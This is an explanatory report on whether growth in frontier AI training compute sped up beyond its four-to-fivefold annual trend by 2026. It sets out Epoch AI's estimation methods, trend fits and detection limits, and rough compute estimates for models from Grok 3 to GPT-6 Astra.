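# Did the growth of frontier AI training compute speed up beyond its earlier trend by 2026?

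## What is being measured, and what a change in trend would look like

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. During training, a program adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, to improve its predictions about a large body of data. Larger models and more data both take more operations, and developers have made much of the progress in AI by increasing both. Training compute for the models that use the most has grown about 5x a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science that an international group of experts writes for governments.

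That report takes its data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI and publishes most of the estimates in this field. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, a database of more than 3,000 models, counts a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out.

The compute used in the largest training runs grew four- to fivefold a year until 2024. Did it grow faster than that through 2026, and if so, why? One possible cause is the US government's move in 2025 from AI safety rules towards measures meant to speed AI construction. Another is demand from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The answers bear on the dispute over whether pro-growth policy sped up frontier AI. If training compute stayed on its earlier trend, it shows no acceleration for the policy to explain. If it grew faster, the policy is one of several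 possible causes, and the date when growth sped up matters a great deal.

### From chips to FLOP

Four numbers determine the compute of a training run. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for developers under the EU's AI Act, combines them in one formula:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of chips, L is the length of the run in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip in operations per second (FLOP/s), and U is utilization, the share of peak speed the chips achieve in practice.

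For example, a training run might use 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. That is close to the rated speed of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. If the chips achieve 40% of their peak speed and the run lasts 10⁷ seconds, a little under four months, the training compute is 10⁴ × 10⁷ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4, or 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4 and Google used 5 × 10²⁵ for Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models.

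The 40% is realistic. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips, and Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page for its database, gives 30–50% as the usual range for large runs.

Developers often don't disclose how many chips they used. If they disclose the size of the model and its training data, outsiders can calculate the number of operations from those instead. Training a standard language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). Two are for making the prediction and four are for working out how to adjust the parameter. One model in the Commission's guidelines has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which comes to about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

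Either method leaves open which operations belong in the total. The European Commission counts the computing that a developer uses to generate private training data, even for samples the developer discards, but not exploratory research, failed experiments or safety evaluations. Epoch AI includes pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage, and records separate fine-tuning stages in another column. The training that turns an ordinary language model into a reasoning model comes after pretraining, so a count that leaves out the later stages could miss growth in them.

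Since the four numbers multiply, their growth factors multiply too. Epoch AI found that since 2018, the number of chips per frontier training run has grown 1.69x a year, the speed of each chip 1.41x, and the length of the run 1.53x, for a combined growth of about 3.6x a year. This is slightly below the 4.2x that Epoch AI measured directly, because many models' records lack at least one of the three numbers. Among models with all three, the combined figure is 4.3x. Utilization contributed little, rising about 1.1x a year across the 22 models with an estimate.

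### Doubling times and logarithmic scales

A quantity that multiplies by the same factor every year grows exponentially. On an ordinary chart, exponential growth always looks as if it has just sped up, because the early years look flat and the most recent ones rise steeply. Analysts therefore use a logarithmic scale, on which each equal step up the axis multiplies the value by ten. Steady exponential growth then appears as a straight line, and a steeper line means a higher annual growth factor.

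Some sources give an annual growth factor and others give a doubling time. A doubling time of d months is equivalent to an annual growth factor of 2^(12/d), so compute that doubles every six months grows 4x per year.

| Doubling time | Annual growth factor | Powers of ten per year | Growth over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2 months | about 5x | 0.70 | about 120x |
| 6 months | 4x | 0.60 | 64x |
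| 7 months | about 3.3x | 0.52 | about 35x |
| 9 months | about 2.5x | 0.40 | 16x |

Every row except the six-month one corresponds to a current estimate. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, as updated in November 2026, the training compute of frontier language models has doubled every 5.2 months since 2020, and the computing power of newly sold chips doubles every nine months. Epoch AI also finds that the record for the largest single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Over three years, a quantity that doubles every 5.2 months grows about 120x, compared with about 35x for one that doubles every seven months.

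### Bends, jumps and scatter

A bend is a lasting change in the annual growth factor, which appears on a logarithmic chart as a new slope. A one-time jump moves the line up but leaves its slope unchanged.

A lasting increase in the growth rate and a one-time jump look the same in the first year. Suppose the compute used in the largest training run grows 4x a year, from 1 unit to 4 and then to 16. The next year it reaches 96, where the old trend would have given 64. This could be the start of a 6x trend, or a one-time jump of 1.5x on top of the usual growth. A year later, compute would reach 576 if the 6x trend continued, 384 if growth returned to 4x after the jump, and 256 if neither had happened.

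Nvidia's AI-related sales rose more than fourfold in 2023, then slowed to growth of about 70% a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A forecast based on 2023's growth alone would have been far too high by the end of 2024.

Individual models also scatter around the trend, because developers release models of different sizes for commercial reasons and outsiders misjudge how large those models are. Epoch AI gives each of its estimates a 90% confidence range. For the best-documented models, the true value should lie within a factor of 3 of the estimate in either direction. The factor is 10 for a middle group and about 31 for models with the least information. GPT-4 is in the last group because its estimate rests on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of the run. When the trend is 4x a year, an error of 3x equals nearly ten months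 of growth, and an error of 31x equals about two and a half years. So a single very large or small model in 2025 or 2026 would prove little about the trend.

Statistical tests can help detect a change in trend, but they need many models and a long period. In its analysis of models up to May 2024, Epoch AI fitted a plain exponential, an exponential with a change of slope, and one with a break in level. It compared them using a score that penalizes each added parameter, since a more flexible line always fits the points at least as well. For notable models (a broader and more varied group than frontier models) released between February 2022 and May 2024, it estimated growth at 4.4x a year, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.5x to 11.8x. That interval includes both a severe slowdown and a more than twofold rise in the growth factor. The period from 2025 to 2026 is about as long, and developers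 now disclose less. Unless the change was very large, it will be hard to establish from estimates of training runs alone, which is the main reason to look at chips, buildings and company accounts as well.

### Five quantities called compute

The size of the largest training run is the total computation it used, measured in FLOP, while the capacity of chips and data centers is a rate, measured in FLOP/s. A run can therefore get bigger because the computers are faster or because they work for longer.

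Analysts mostly measure capacity in H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates these by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of the H100, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has a peak about 2.3 times that of the H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e. The measure is based on chip specifications, and real performance can differ.

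New capacity is the computing power of the AI chips that manufacturers sell in a given quarter. Installed capacity is the total in place at a given time. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were operating at that date if buyers need one quarter to install a chip, or about 12 million if they need two.

The largest single site gets the most press coverage. In November 2026 it was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with a capacity that Epoch AI estimates at 1.5 million H100e. A site's capacity limits the size of a training run at that site, but a developer can also spread a run over several sites.

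A lab's total computing covers everything it uses for research, training and inference (running finished models for customers). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) counts the chips a lab uses rather than those it owns, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips and Google's AI lab has no access to many of the chips its parent company owns. By this count, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025. The final training of a model can use only a very small share of a lab's computing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs for released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest went to experiments, generating training data and basic research.

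### Why the growth rates differ

Training compute can grow faster than the speed of the machines because developers can let runs last longer. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, compared the computing speed of the largest company-owned, single-campus systems with the speed that the largest training runs required. From 2019 to 2025 the systems' speed grew 3.0x a year and the required speed grew 3.4x, a difference that was not statistically significant. The runs also became 1.4x longer each year. Multiplying 3.0 by 1.4 gives 4.2, which matches the measured annual growth of training compute. The largest systems had about ten times the speed that the largest runs needed, so a developer could also enlarge a run by using more of an existing machine.

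Training runs can't keep getting longer indefinitely, because a run that takes years would produce an outdated model. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* puts growth in frontier training compute at 4.8x a year, and calculates that it would have been 3.2x a year for runs with a fixed length of one year. If runs stopped getting longer, growth would fall towards 3.2x even without any problem in the supply of chips.

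A lab's compute can also grow faster than the world's supply if the lab takes a larger share of it. OpenAI's compute grew about 4x in 2025, while the world's installed capacity tripled. Epoch AI considers a simple case where two labs together hold 20% of the total and keep growing at those rates. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five, which is a long time in this field. After that, they can grow no faster than the industry as a whole.

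A lab's managers decide how much of its compute goes into a final training run, so the compute used in final runs can fall even as the lab spends more on compute overall. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. In the same year, OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development was on course to rise from about $5 billion to about $9 billion.

After a surge in chip sales, installed capacity can keep growing faster than new capacity because it started from the small base of earlier years. For example, if yearly sales go from 1 to 6, 15 and then 37.5, they grow 6x in the first year and 2.5x in each of the next two. Installed capacity, the running total of those sales, goes from 1 to 7, 22 and then 59.5, so it grows 3.1x and then 2.7x in the two years after the surge.

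If computing power grows 3x in a year and training runs also become 1.5x longer, training compute grows 4.5x. Growth of 3x a year in chips is therefore consistent with the trend of 4–5x a year in training runs. It should instead be compared with the earlier growth in chips. Epoch AI previously estimated that installed capacity has grown by roughly 3.3x a year since 2022, which is slightly faster than 3x. Growth in chip sales could also speed up without growth in training compute doing so, since the labs might use the additional chips to serve customers.

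## How the four-to-fivefold trend was estimated before 2025

Early estimates of the growth in training compute disagreed widely. In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI looked at 15 AI systems and found that compute had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5x a year. In 2021 Alex Lyzhov added seven newer models and argued that growth had stalled, with compute taking more than two years to double after 2018. GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, was trained with only 1.5x the compute of AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from 2017.

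To resolve the disagreement, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected data on 123 systems going back to 1952. They attributed the conflicting results to small samples and to fitting a single trend to two different groups of models. AlphaGo Zero, for example, used far more compute than other models of its time, so it steepened a trend that ended in 2018 and flattened one that started then. In the larger dataset, compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards. Compute for the very largest models, from late 2015 on, seemed to grow more slowly, doubling every ten months (about 2.3x a year). Sevilla and colleagues warned that this slower rate might be noise because there were fewer than 20 such models.

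### The 2024 study

The figure of 4–5x a year comes from a study that Epoch AI published in 2024. It used 333 compute estimates for notable models released between 2010 and May 2024, up from 98 in the 2022 work. A model counted as notable if it had a paper with over 1,000 citations, set a record on a recognized benchmark, had historical importance or ran in a widely used product. These criteria cover very different models. For 10 February 2022 alone, Epoch AI lists both Google's chatbot model LaMDA, at 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP, and ProteinBERT, an academic protein model, at 6.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, a more than 5,000-fold difference.

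Epoch AI picked the frontier models from this list by the top-ten rule. It had previously required a model to be at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for its two-year window, on a logarithmic scale. On the same data, the old rule gives growth of 3.7x a year since 2010, and the new one gives 5.3x. The choice of ten matters much less, since any cut-off between the top 5 and the top 20 gives a figure from 5.15x to 5.44x.

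For each group of models, the researchers fitted a straight line to the logarithm of compute:

log₁₀ C = a + b × t

Here C is training compute, t is the release date in years, and the annual growth factor is 10ᵇ. A slope b of 0.62, for example, means growth of about 4.2x a year. The uncertainty range came from a bootstrap, which fitted the line again to 1,000 new samples, each drawn at random from the original list of models with repeats allowed. The range covers the middle 90% of the results. A bootstrap shows how much the answer depends on which models are in the list, but it can't reveal an error that affects all the estimates in the same direction.

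| Group of models | Period up to May 2024 | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | from 2010 | 4.1x | 3.7x–4.6x |
| Frontier models | from 2010 | 5.3x | 4.9x–5.7x |
| Frontier models, after the slowdown | from about 2018 | 4.2x | 3.6x–4.9x |
| Notable language models | from June 2017 | 9.5x | 7.4x–12.2x |
| Ten largest language models | from about mid-2020 | 5.0x | 3.1x–7.3x |

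The 9.5x for language models comes mostly from catching up. In 2017 they were small compared with the largest AI systems of other kinds, and developers enlarged them quickly until they reached the frontier around 2020, with GPT-3. After that, the largest language models could grow only as fast as the frontier, about 5x a year. A lab or a type of model that starts behind can therefore grow much faster than the trend for years without moving the frontier.

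Training compute for the largest models of individual companies grew at similar rates: 5.3x a year at OpenAI, 4.9x at Google DeepMind and 7.1x at Meta, all with wide intervals. Counting only OpenAI's flagship GPT models gives 10.9x a year, but that estimate is based on five models and has an interval of 4x to 63x. Epoch AI recommended 4–5x a year as a summary of all these results and as the baseline for forecasts.

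The baseline is in effect a trend in pretraining compute. According to Epoch AI, pretraining accounted for 90–99% of all training compute when European legislators drafted the AI Act, so estimates were about the same whether or not they included later stages of training.

### The slowdown around 2018

A straight line roughly fits almost any growing series, so Epoch AI tested whether growth had changed by comparing four curves: a plain exponential, a kinked exponential whose growth rate changes at a break date, one that can also jump at the break, and a hyperbola, whose growth rate keeps rising until the curve reaches infinity at a finite date.

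The score that penalizes added parameters was the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = k × ln n − 2 × ln L

Here n is the number of models, k is the number of adjustable parameters in the curve, and L is the likelihood, which measures how well the curve fits the data. A lower score is better. With 333 models, each extra parameter adds 5.8 points (ln 333), so the score falls only if the fit improves enough to offset them. As a second test, the researchers divided the models into ten groups, fitted each curve to nine of them and measured how well it predicted the tenth.

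For notable models, no curve did reliably better than the plain exponential. The kinked curve scored 6.2 points worse, the curve with a jump 9.5 points worse and the hyperbola 2.7 points worse, although the hyperbola was very slightly better at predicting models left out of the fit. In the best kinked fit, growth accelerated to 5.6x a year in December 2018. But across the bootstrap samples, the date of the break ranged from November 2013 to October 2023, and the growth rate after it ranged from 3.9x to more than 100,000x a year. Epoch AI concluded that it could not rule out an acceleration.

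The result was much clearer for frontier models. The table below shows the scores with and without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. Scores are comparable only within a column.

| Curve | BIC, all frontier models | Growth after the break | BIC, without the two AlphaGo models | Growth after the break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain exponential | 239.3 | none (5.3x throughout) | 222.4 | none (5.3x throughout) |
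| Kinked | 201.4 | 3.3x | 201.5 | 4.2x |
| With a jump | 195.1 | 4.4x | 203.2 | 4.8x |
| Hyperbola | 276.1 | n/a | 261.6 | n/a |

Both curves with a break fit the data better than the plain exponential in every bootstrap sample, and growth after the break was slower than the 5.3x average for the whole period. The hyperbola fit worst. All four fits put the most likely date of the break in 2018, but the interval for the kink ran from October 2016 to August 2019 when the AlphaGo models were excluded. Growth at the frontier therefore slowed once before. The usually quoted 4.2x comes from the kinked fit without AlphaGo, and other reasonable choices give estimates from 3.3x to 4.8x.

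It is less clear whether the 2018 change was purely a bend or involved a jump, even with about six years of data after it. Without the AlphaGo models, the kinked curve scores only 1.7 points better than the curve with a jump, which is too little to choose between them. With those models included, the curve with a jump scores better.

They left out the AlphaGo models because most of the computing went into simulating games to generate training data, which was unusual at the time. That reason would be harder to defend today, since reasoning models also learn by reinforcement learning from their own attempts. Estimates of AlphaGo Zero's compute also differ widely. In Lyzhov's comparison, it used roughly 2 × 10²³ FLOP, about two thirds as much as GPT-3. Epoch AI has since listed it at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, some 300 times less. At that size it would not be an outlier, because Google had used ten times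 as much for a translation system a year earlier.

Epoch AI offers one tentative explanation for the slowdown. Until about 2018, researchers ran experiments that were small compared with the hardware already available, so they could scale up quickly by using more of it. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips, which took longer to build.

### Checking the trend against GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra

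Epoch AI also checked whether the trend roughly predicted the training compute of individual models. It started from GPT-3, which OpenAI released in late May 2020 and trained with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and calculated how much compute the largest models of 2023 should have used if growth had been 4x or 5x a year. The rows for 3x and 7x below extend this calculation.

| Growth per year from GPT-3 | GPT-4 (March 2023) | Gemini Ultra (December 2023) |
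|---|---|---|
| 3x | 0.7 × 10²⁵ | 1.4 × 10²⁵ |
| 4x | 1 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁵ |
| 5x | 3 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10²⁵ |
| 7x | 7 × 10²⁵ | 29 × 10²⁵ |
| Estimated actual compute | 2 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ |

Both models fall between the results for 4x and 5x. This is weaker evidence for the trend than it appears, because the growth rate was estimated from data that included both models. A forecaster in June 2020 would have had only the earlier models, whose training compute grew 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x for frontier models. Forecasts of Gemini Ultra's training compute based on these two rates would have differed by a factor of about 15. The frontier trend, which seems the natural one to use for the largest model, would have given more than five times the actual figure because it still included the fast growth from before 2018.

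### Later estimates

Epoch AI now estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. Its November 2026 update kept that figure. The difference from the earlier 4.2x doesn't show an acceleration, because the 4.2x covers the ten largest models of any kind since 2018, while the 5x covers the five largest language models since 2020. The closest match in the 2024 study is 5.0x a year for the largest language models since mid-2020, so the estimate has hardly changed.

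The estimated growth rate for notable models rose from 4.1x a year in the 2024 study to 4.7x in a later Epoch AI fit to 428 models, including models up to September 2025. The later estimate has a 90% interval of 4.3x to 5.2x, which overlaps with the earlier study's interval. The rules for the list had also changed in the meantime. By September 2025 a model could qualify because it had cost more than a million dollars to train, which few models had in the early 2010s. Under the current rules, in Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a highly cited paper needs over 5,000 citations instead of 1,000. Adding expensive recent models makes the line steeper by raising its end. Epoch AI usually adds the most prominent new models within days, while others can take months. Since prominent models tend to be large, this delay could push up the most recent part of the trend.

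These problems affect frontier models less, because they qualify on compute alone.

### Where the growth came from

Since 2018, the number of chips per frontier run has grown 1.69x a year, the length of the run 1.53x and the speed of each chip 1.41x. Because these factors multiply, Epoch AI uses logarithms to calculate each one's share of the growth in compute. The share due to more chips is ln 1.69 divided by the sum of the three logarithms, or 0.52 / 1.29, which is about 40%. Longer runs account for about a third and faster chips for about a quarter. Among the five largest models at each date, more chips account for almost half of the growth.

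Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10,000 chips to train GPT-3 and 25,000 to train GPT-4, and that Google used about 57,000 to train Gemini Ultra. From GPT-3 to Gemini Ultra, the number of chips rose 5.7x and training compute rose about 160x. The remaining factor of 28 came mainly from faster chips and longer training runs.

Spending has closely followed the growth in chips and run length. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) applied the same top-10 rule to 45 models and estimated the hardware and energy cost of each model's final training run. The paper spread the price of the chips over their useful life and counted only the share used by each run. Costs had grown 2.4x a year since 2016, with a 95% interval of 2.0x to 3.1x. A second method, based on chip rental prices, gave 2.6x a year, as does multiplying the growth in chips by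 the growth in run length. If chips kept improving and runs kept getting longer at their old pace, raising growth in compute from 5x to 7x a year would require costs to grow about 3.4x a year instead of 2.4x.

Run length is the only source of growth with a known limit. A developer who wants a finished model by a certain date can start early and train for longer, or start later with better chips and algorithms. Suppose chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate g per year, and a run uses the same chips and algorithms throughout. The value of a run of L years is then proportional to L × e^(−gL), which is greatest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve 3x a year and chip performance per dollar 1.35x, or 4.05x together. So g is ln 4.05, or 1.40, and the best run length is 0.71 years, about 8.6 months. Allowing for uncertainty in the inputs, the limit is between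 6 and 14 months.

In a sample of 38 large language models released since 2020, training runs became 1.4x longer each year. At that rate, they would reach the limit on run length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Growth in training compute would then slow unless developers added chips faster or spread runs over more data centers.

Some labs may already have reached the limit on run length, which makes an acceleration in 2025 and 2026 harder to detect. If the contribution from chips had grown 1.4x faster while runs stopped getting longer, the two changes would have cancelled out, and training compute would still have grown about 5x a year.

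### How large a change two years of data could show

Epoch AI estimated that training compute for notable models released between February 2022 and May 2024 grew 4.4x a year, with an interval of 1.5x to 11.8x. Frontier models vary less in compute, so an estimate based on them should be more precise, but there are fewer of them.

Suppose that ten frontier models come out over two years, one every 0.2 years, and that compute truly grows 4.5x a year. Each model is scattered around the trend by a factor of two, meaning that the standard deviation σ of the natural logarithm is ln 2, or 0.69. The standard error of the fitted growth rate is

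SE = σ / √Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

where tᵢ is the release date of each model and t̄ is the average date. The sum under the root is 3.3, so the standard error is 0.69 / 1.82, or 0.38. A 95% range is 1.96 standard errors either way, which is a factor of e^0.75, or 2.1. The estimate would therefore fall anywhere from about 2x to 9.5x a year, even though the true figure is 4.5x.

Growth would have to rise from 4.5x to about 13x a year for there to be an 80% chance of detecting a statistically significant change.

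A scatter of two is also optimistically low. For the best-documented models, the 90% range of a factor of 3 corresponds to a standard deviation of a factor of about two, so errors in the estimates alone would account for all of the scatter, leaving none for real differences between models. For the middle group, whose estimates are good to within a factor of 10, the standard deviation is a factor of about four. The range would then run from 1x, meaning no growth, to 20x.

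A more realistic speedup would be much smaller, such as from 5x to 7x a year. Over two years, the largest training run would then grow 49x instead of 25x. That difference is only about twofold, less than the possible error in a single well-documented estimate. It also equals about five months of growth at the old rate, so a lab could produce the same gap by releasing one large model five months earlier than expected.

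Epoch AI tested whether Gemini Ultra marked an acceleration in Google's training compute. Curves with a break had better BIC scores than a plain exponential, but they were worse at predicting AI models left out of the fit. The plain exponential gave growth of 4.9x a year. Growth after the break was slower in the kinked fit, at 3.5x a year, and faster in the fit with a jump, at 5.2x. Epoch AI found no decisive evidence that Google had sped up.

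Covering a longer period would narrow the range more than adding models would. In the example, having 40 models instead of ten models over the same two years narrows the range to between 3.1x and 6.5x. Following the original pace of releases for four years gives only 20 models but a narrower range, 3.5x to 5.9x, because dates further apart make the estimate of the slope more precise.

An analyst can also get a narrower range by assuming no jump, so that the new trend must start where the old one ended. If the old trend is known exactly, the ten models then give a range of 3.1x to 6.5x, and growth of 7x would have about a 64% chance of being distinguishable from the old trend. But if compute had jumped once and then returned to its old growth rate, this method would wrongly show a change in the growth rate.

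Fitting a single line to the whole period since 2020 gives a narrower interval, but it averages out recent changes. If models were spread evenly from 2020 to 2026, and compute grew 5x a year for the first five years and 7x a year for the last two, the fitted growth rate would be about 5.3x a year. That rounds to the same 5x that Epoch AI reported in November 2026.

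## Estimates for the largest training runs of 2025 and 2026

Estimates for the largest recent runs are based on a few disclosed chip counts, remarks about cost, and benchmark scores. The table below compares them with projections that assume compute grew 4x or 5x a year from GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020. The table gives all compute figures in units of 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Model | Release | Estimate | Basis | GPT-3 line at 4x and 5x a year |
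|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6 | Hardware and training time | 2.1 and 6.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.64 | Benchmark scores | 2.2 and 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 | Comparison with other Claude models | 3.0 and 9.1 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 | Chip-hours | 3.6 and 11 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | about 10 | Guess from Anthropic's computing supply | 10 and 37 |
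| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about 9 | Chip count, with the other inputs assumed | 18 and 72 |

The two Grok models fall between the lines, and the two 2026 models are on or below the 4x line. But the estimates differ greatly in quality, and those for 2026 are the least reliable.

### The runs of 2025

Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceXAI, released Grok 3 in February 2025. It was the first model with estimated training compute above 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). In a mid-2025 list of 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI estimates Grok 3's training compute at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP and gives the estimate its highest precision rating. The estimate is based on the training time, the available hardware and statements by xAI and Musk. It is plausible, since 100,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would do that much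 computation in 133 days.

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 later the same month. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a seventh of the figure for Grok 3, and rates the estimate as low-precision. Epoch AI lists GPT-4.5 among the models whose compute it inferred from benchmark scores, a method it uses when a developer discloses too little for a direct calculation.

For each benchmark, the researchers fit an S-shaped curve of score against training compute, using models whose compute is known. They then read off the compute at which the curve reaches the new model's score. The final estimate is the median across benchmarks. Since newer models need less compute to reach a given score, the researchers fit the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

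Epoch AI tested the method by leaving out models with known compute one at a time and estimating each one's compute from the rest. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model, was too high by a factor of 4.6. The largest model in the test, Llama 3.1 405B, used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so estimates for larger models are extrapolations. The method is also less precise near the top of a benchmark, where a small difference in score corresponds to a large difference in compute.

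Spending data allow a much higher figure for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $500 million on final training runs in 2024, including this model's. At $2 per H100-hour, that buys 250 million hours, or 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP if each chip has a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and runs at 40% utilization. Some of the money went to other models, so this is closer to an upper limit than a best estimate, but it is more than five times the figure from benchmarks. GPT-4.5 may have used nearly as much training compute as Grok 3 or several times less.

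Epoch AI's estimate for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, starts from the training cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Epoch AI took this to mean roughly 1–4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which agreed with the model's benchmark scores. Opus 4 was larger and probably had a larger training run, so Epoch AI put it between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It listed the model at 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and labelled that number speculative.

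xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. Its estimated compute is about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI also estimates that the run cost $490 million and used 310 GWh of electricity. Its calculations from chip rental prices and from hardware prices gave the same cost.

The cost and compute figures can be checked against each other. At the rental price Epoch AI used, about $2.05 per H100-hour, $490 million pays for 240 million hours. Chips running at a full 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for that long would perform 8.6 × 10²⁶ operations, so 5 × 10²⁶ implies an unusually high utilization of 58%. At 40% utilization, the total would be 3.4 × 10²⁶. Doing part of the training with less precise numbers, which chips process faster, could explain the difference. Grok 4's estimate is only 9% above Grok 3's, far less than the uncertainty in either, so it is impossible to tell from these estimates which run was larger.

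A month later, OpenAI released GPT-5, which it had trained with less compute than GPT-4.5. Each earlier GPT generation had used roughly 100 times the compute of the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* pointed out that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to keep that pace.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The 10²⁷ FLOP figure for its training compute is an outside guess based on Anthropic's total computing capacity, with no information about the run itself. It falls almost exactly on the 4x trend line for that month, but this only weakly supports the trend, because anyone guessing a new model's training compute is likely to have the trend in mind.

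The model's price is a second clue to its training compute. Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos cost about five times more to use, which suggested a model about five times larger. A model with five times the parameters needs five times the compute if the amount of data stays the same, or 25 times if developers increase the data in proportion, as they often do to get the best result from a given budget. Applying these multipliers to Epoch AI's figure for Claude Opus 4 gives a range of 7.5 × 10²⁶ to 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

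That range runs from below the 4x line to just above the 5x line, even before allowing for the uncertainty about Opus 4. Opus 4 was also almost a year old by then, and Anthropic had since released newer Opus models. A high price can reflect a chip shortage or a bigger profit margin as well as a bigger model.

Todd thought Anthropic might have increased training compute by an unusually large amount in a single step. If so, the company would have brought forward progress that was due later and couldn't repeat the increase at the same pace, so it would be a one-time increase rather than a lasting change in the growth rate.

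### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The model came from the company's largest training run so far, which used more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said it was the company's first run on that many chips, but that OpenAI was not discussing the model's internal details. Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, said the chips were for pretraining, according to the Chinese business journalist 吕 (2026) in *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战*.

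Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that OpenAI had trained the model on "~100K+ Nvidia Grace Blackwell NVLink72", a system with 72 Blackwell GPUs per rack. He must have meant 100,000 GPUs, which agrees with what OpenAI said. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) took the number to mean racks, but 100,000 racks would hold 7.2 million GPUs, with the computing power of about 18 million H100s. Manufacturers had sold only about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025.

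A Blackwell GPU in one of these racks has a peak speed of about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, the traditional format for training. Assuming 40% utilization and a run of 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the formula for training compute gives:

C = 100,000 × 8.64 × 10⁶ × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Only the number and type of chips come from OpenAI and Nvidia. The length of the run, the number format and the utilization are assumptions.

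The estimate depends on the number format because the chips are twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, at about 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Developers have been moving to 8-bit for parts of training, although they have to keep rounding errors from harming the model. If OpenAI used 8-bit throughout with the same utilization, the estimate would double to 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP. But 8-bit operations are less precise, so they aren't fully equivalent to the 16-bit operations in estimates for older models.

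The evidence for the length of the run is indirect. Thompson (2026), in *GPT-6*, guessed that pretraining lasted about 180 days, from about January to about July 2026. Part of the evidence is that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on 12 March that the company was training a model at its site in Abilene, Texas, that he hoped would be the world's best. He didn't name the model and may have meant GPT-5.5, which OpenAI finished training that month. By 1 August OpenAI was publishing mathematical results from an internal version of Astra, so most of its training must have been over by then.

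"More than 100,000" could also mean 120,000 or 150,000. The next table varies the duration, the format and the number of chips, and holds utilization at 40%. Figures are again in units of 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Length of run | 100,000 chips, 16-bit | 100,000 chips, 8-bit | 150,000 chips, 16-bit | 150,000 chips, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 5 | 10 | 8 | 16 |
| 100 days | 9 | 17 | 13 | 26 |
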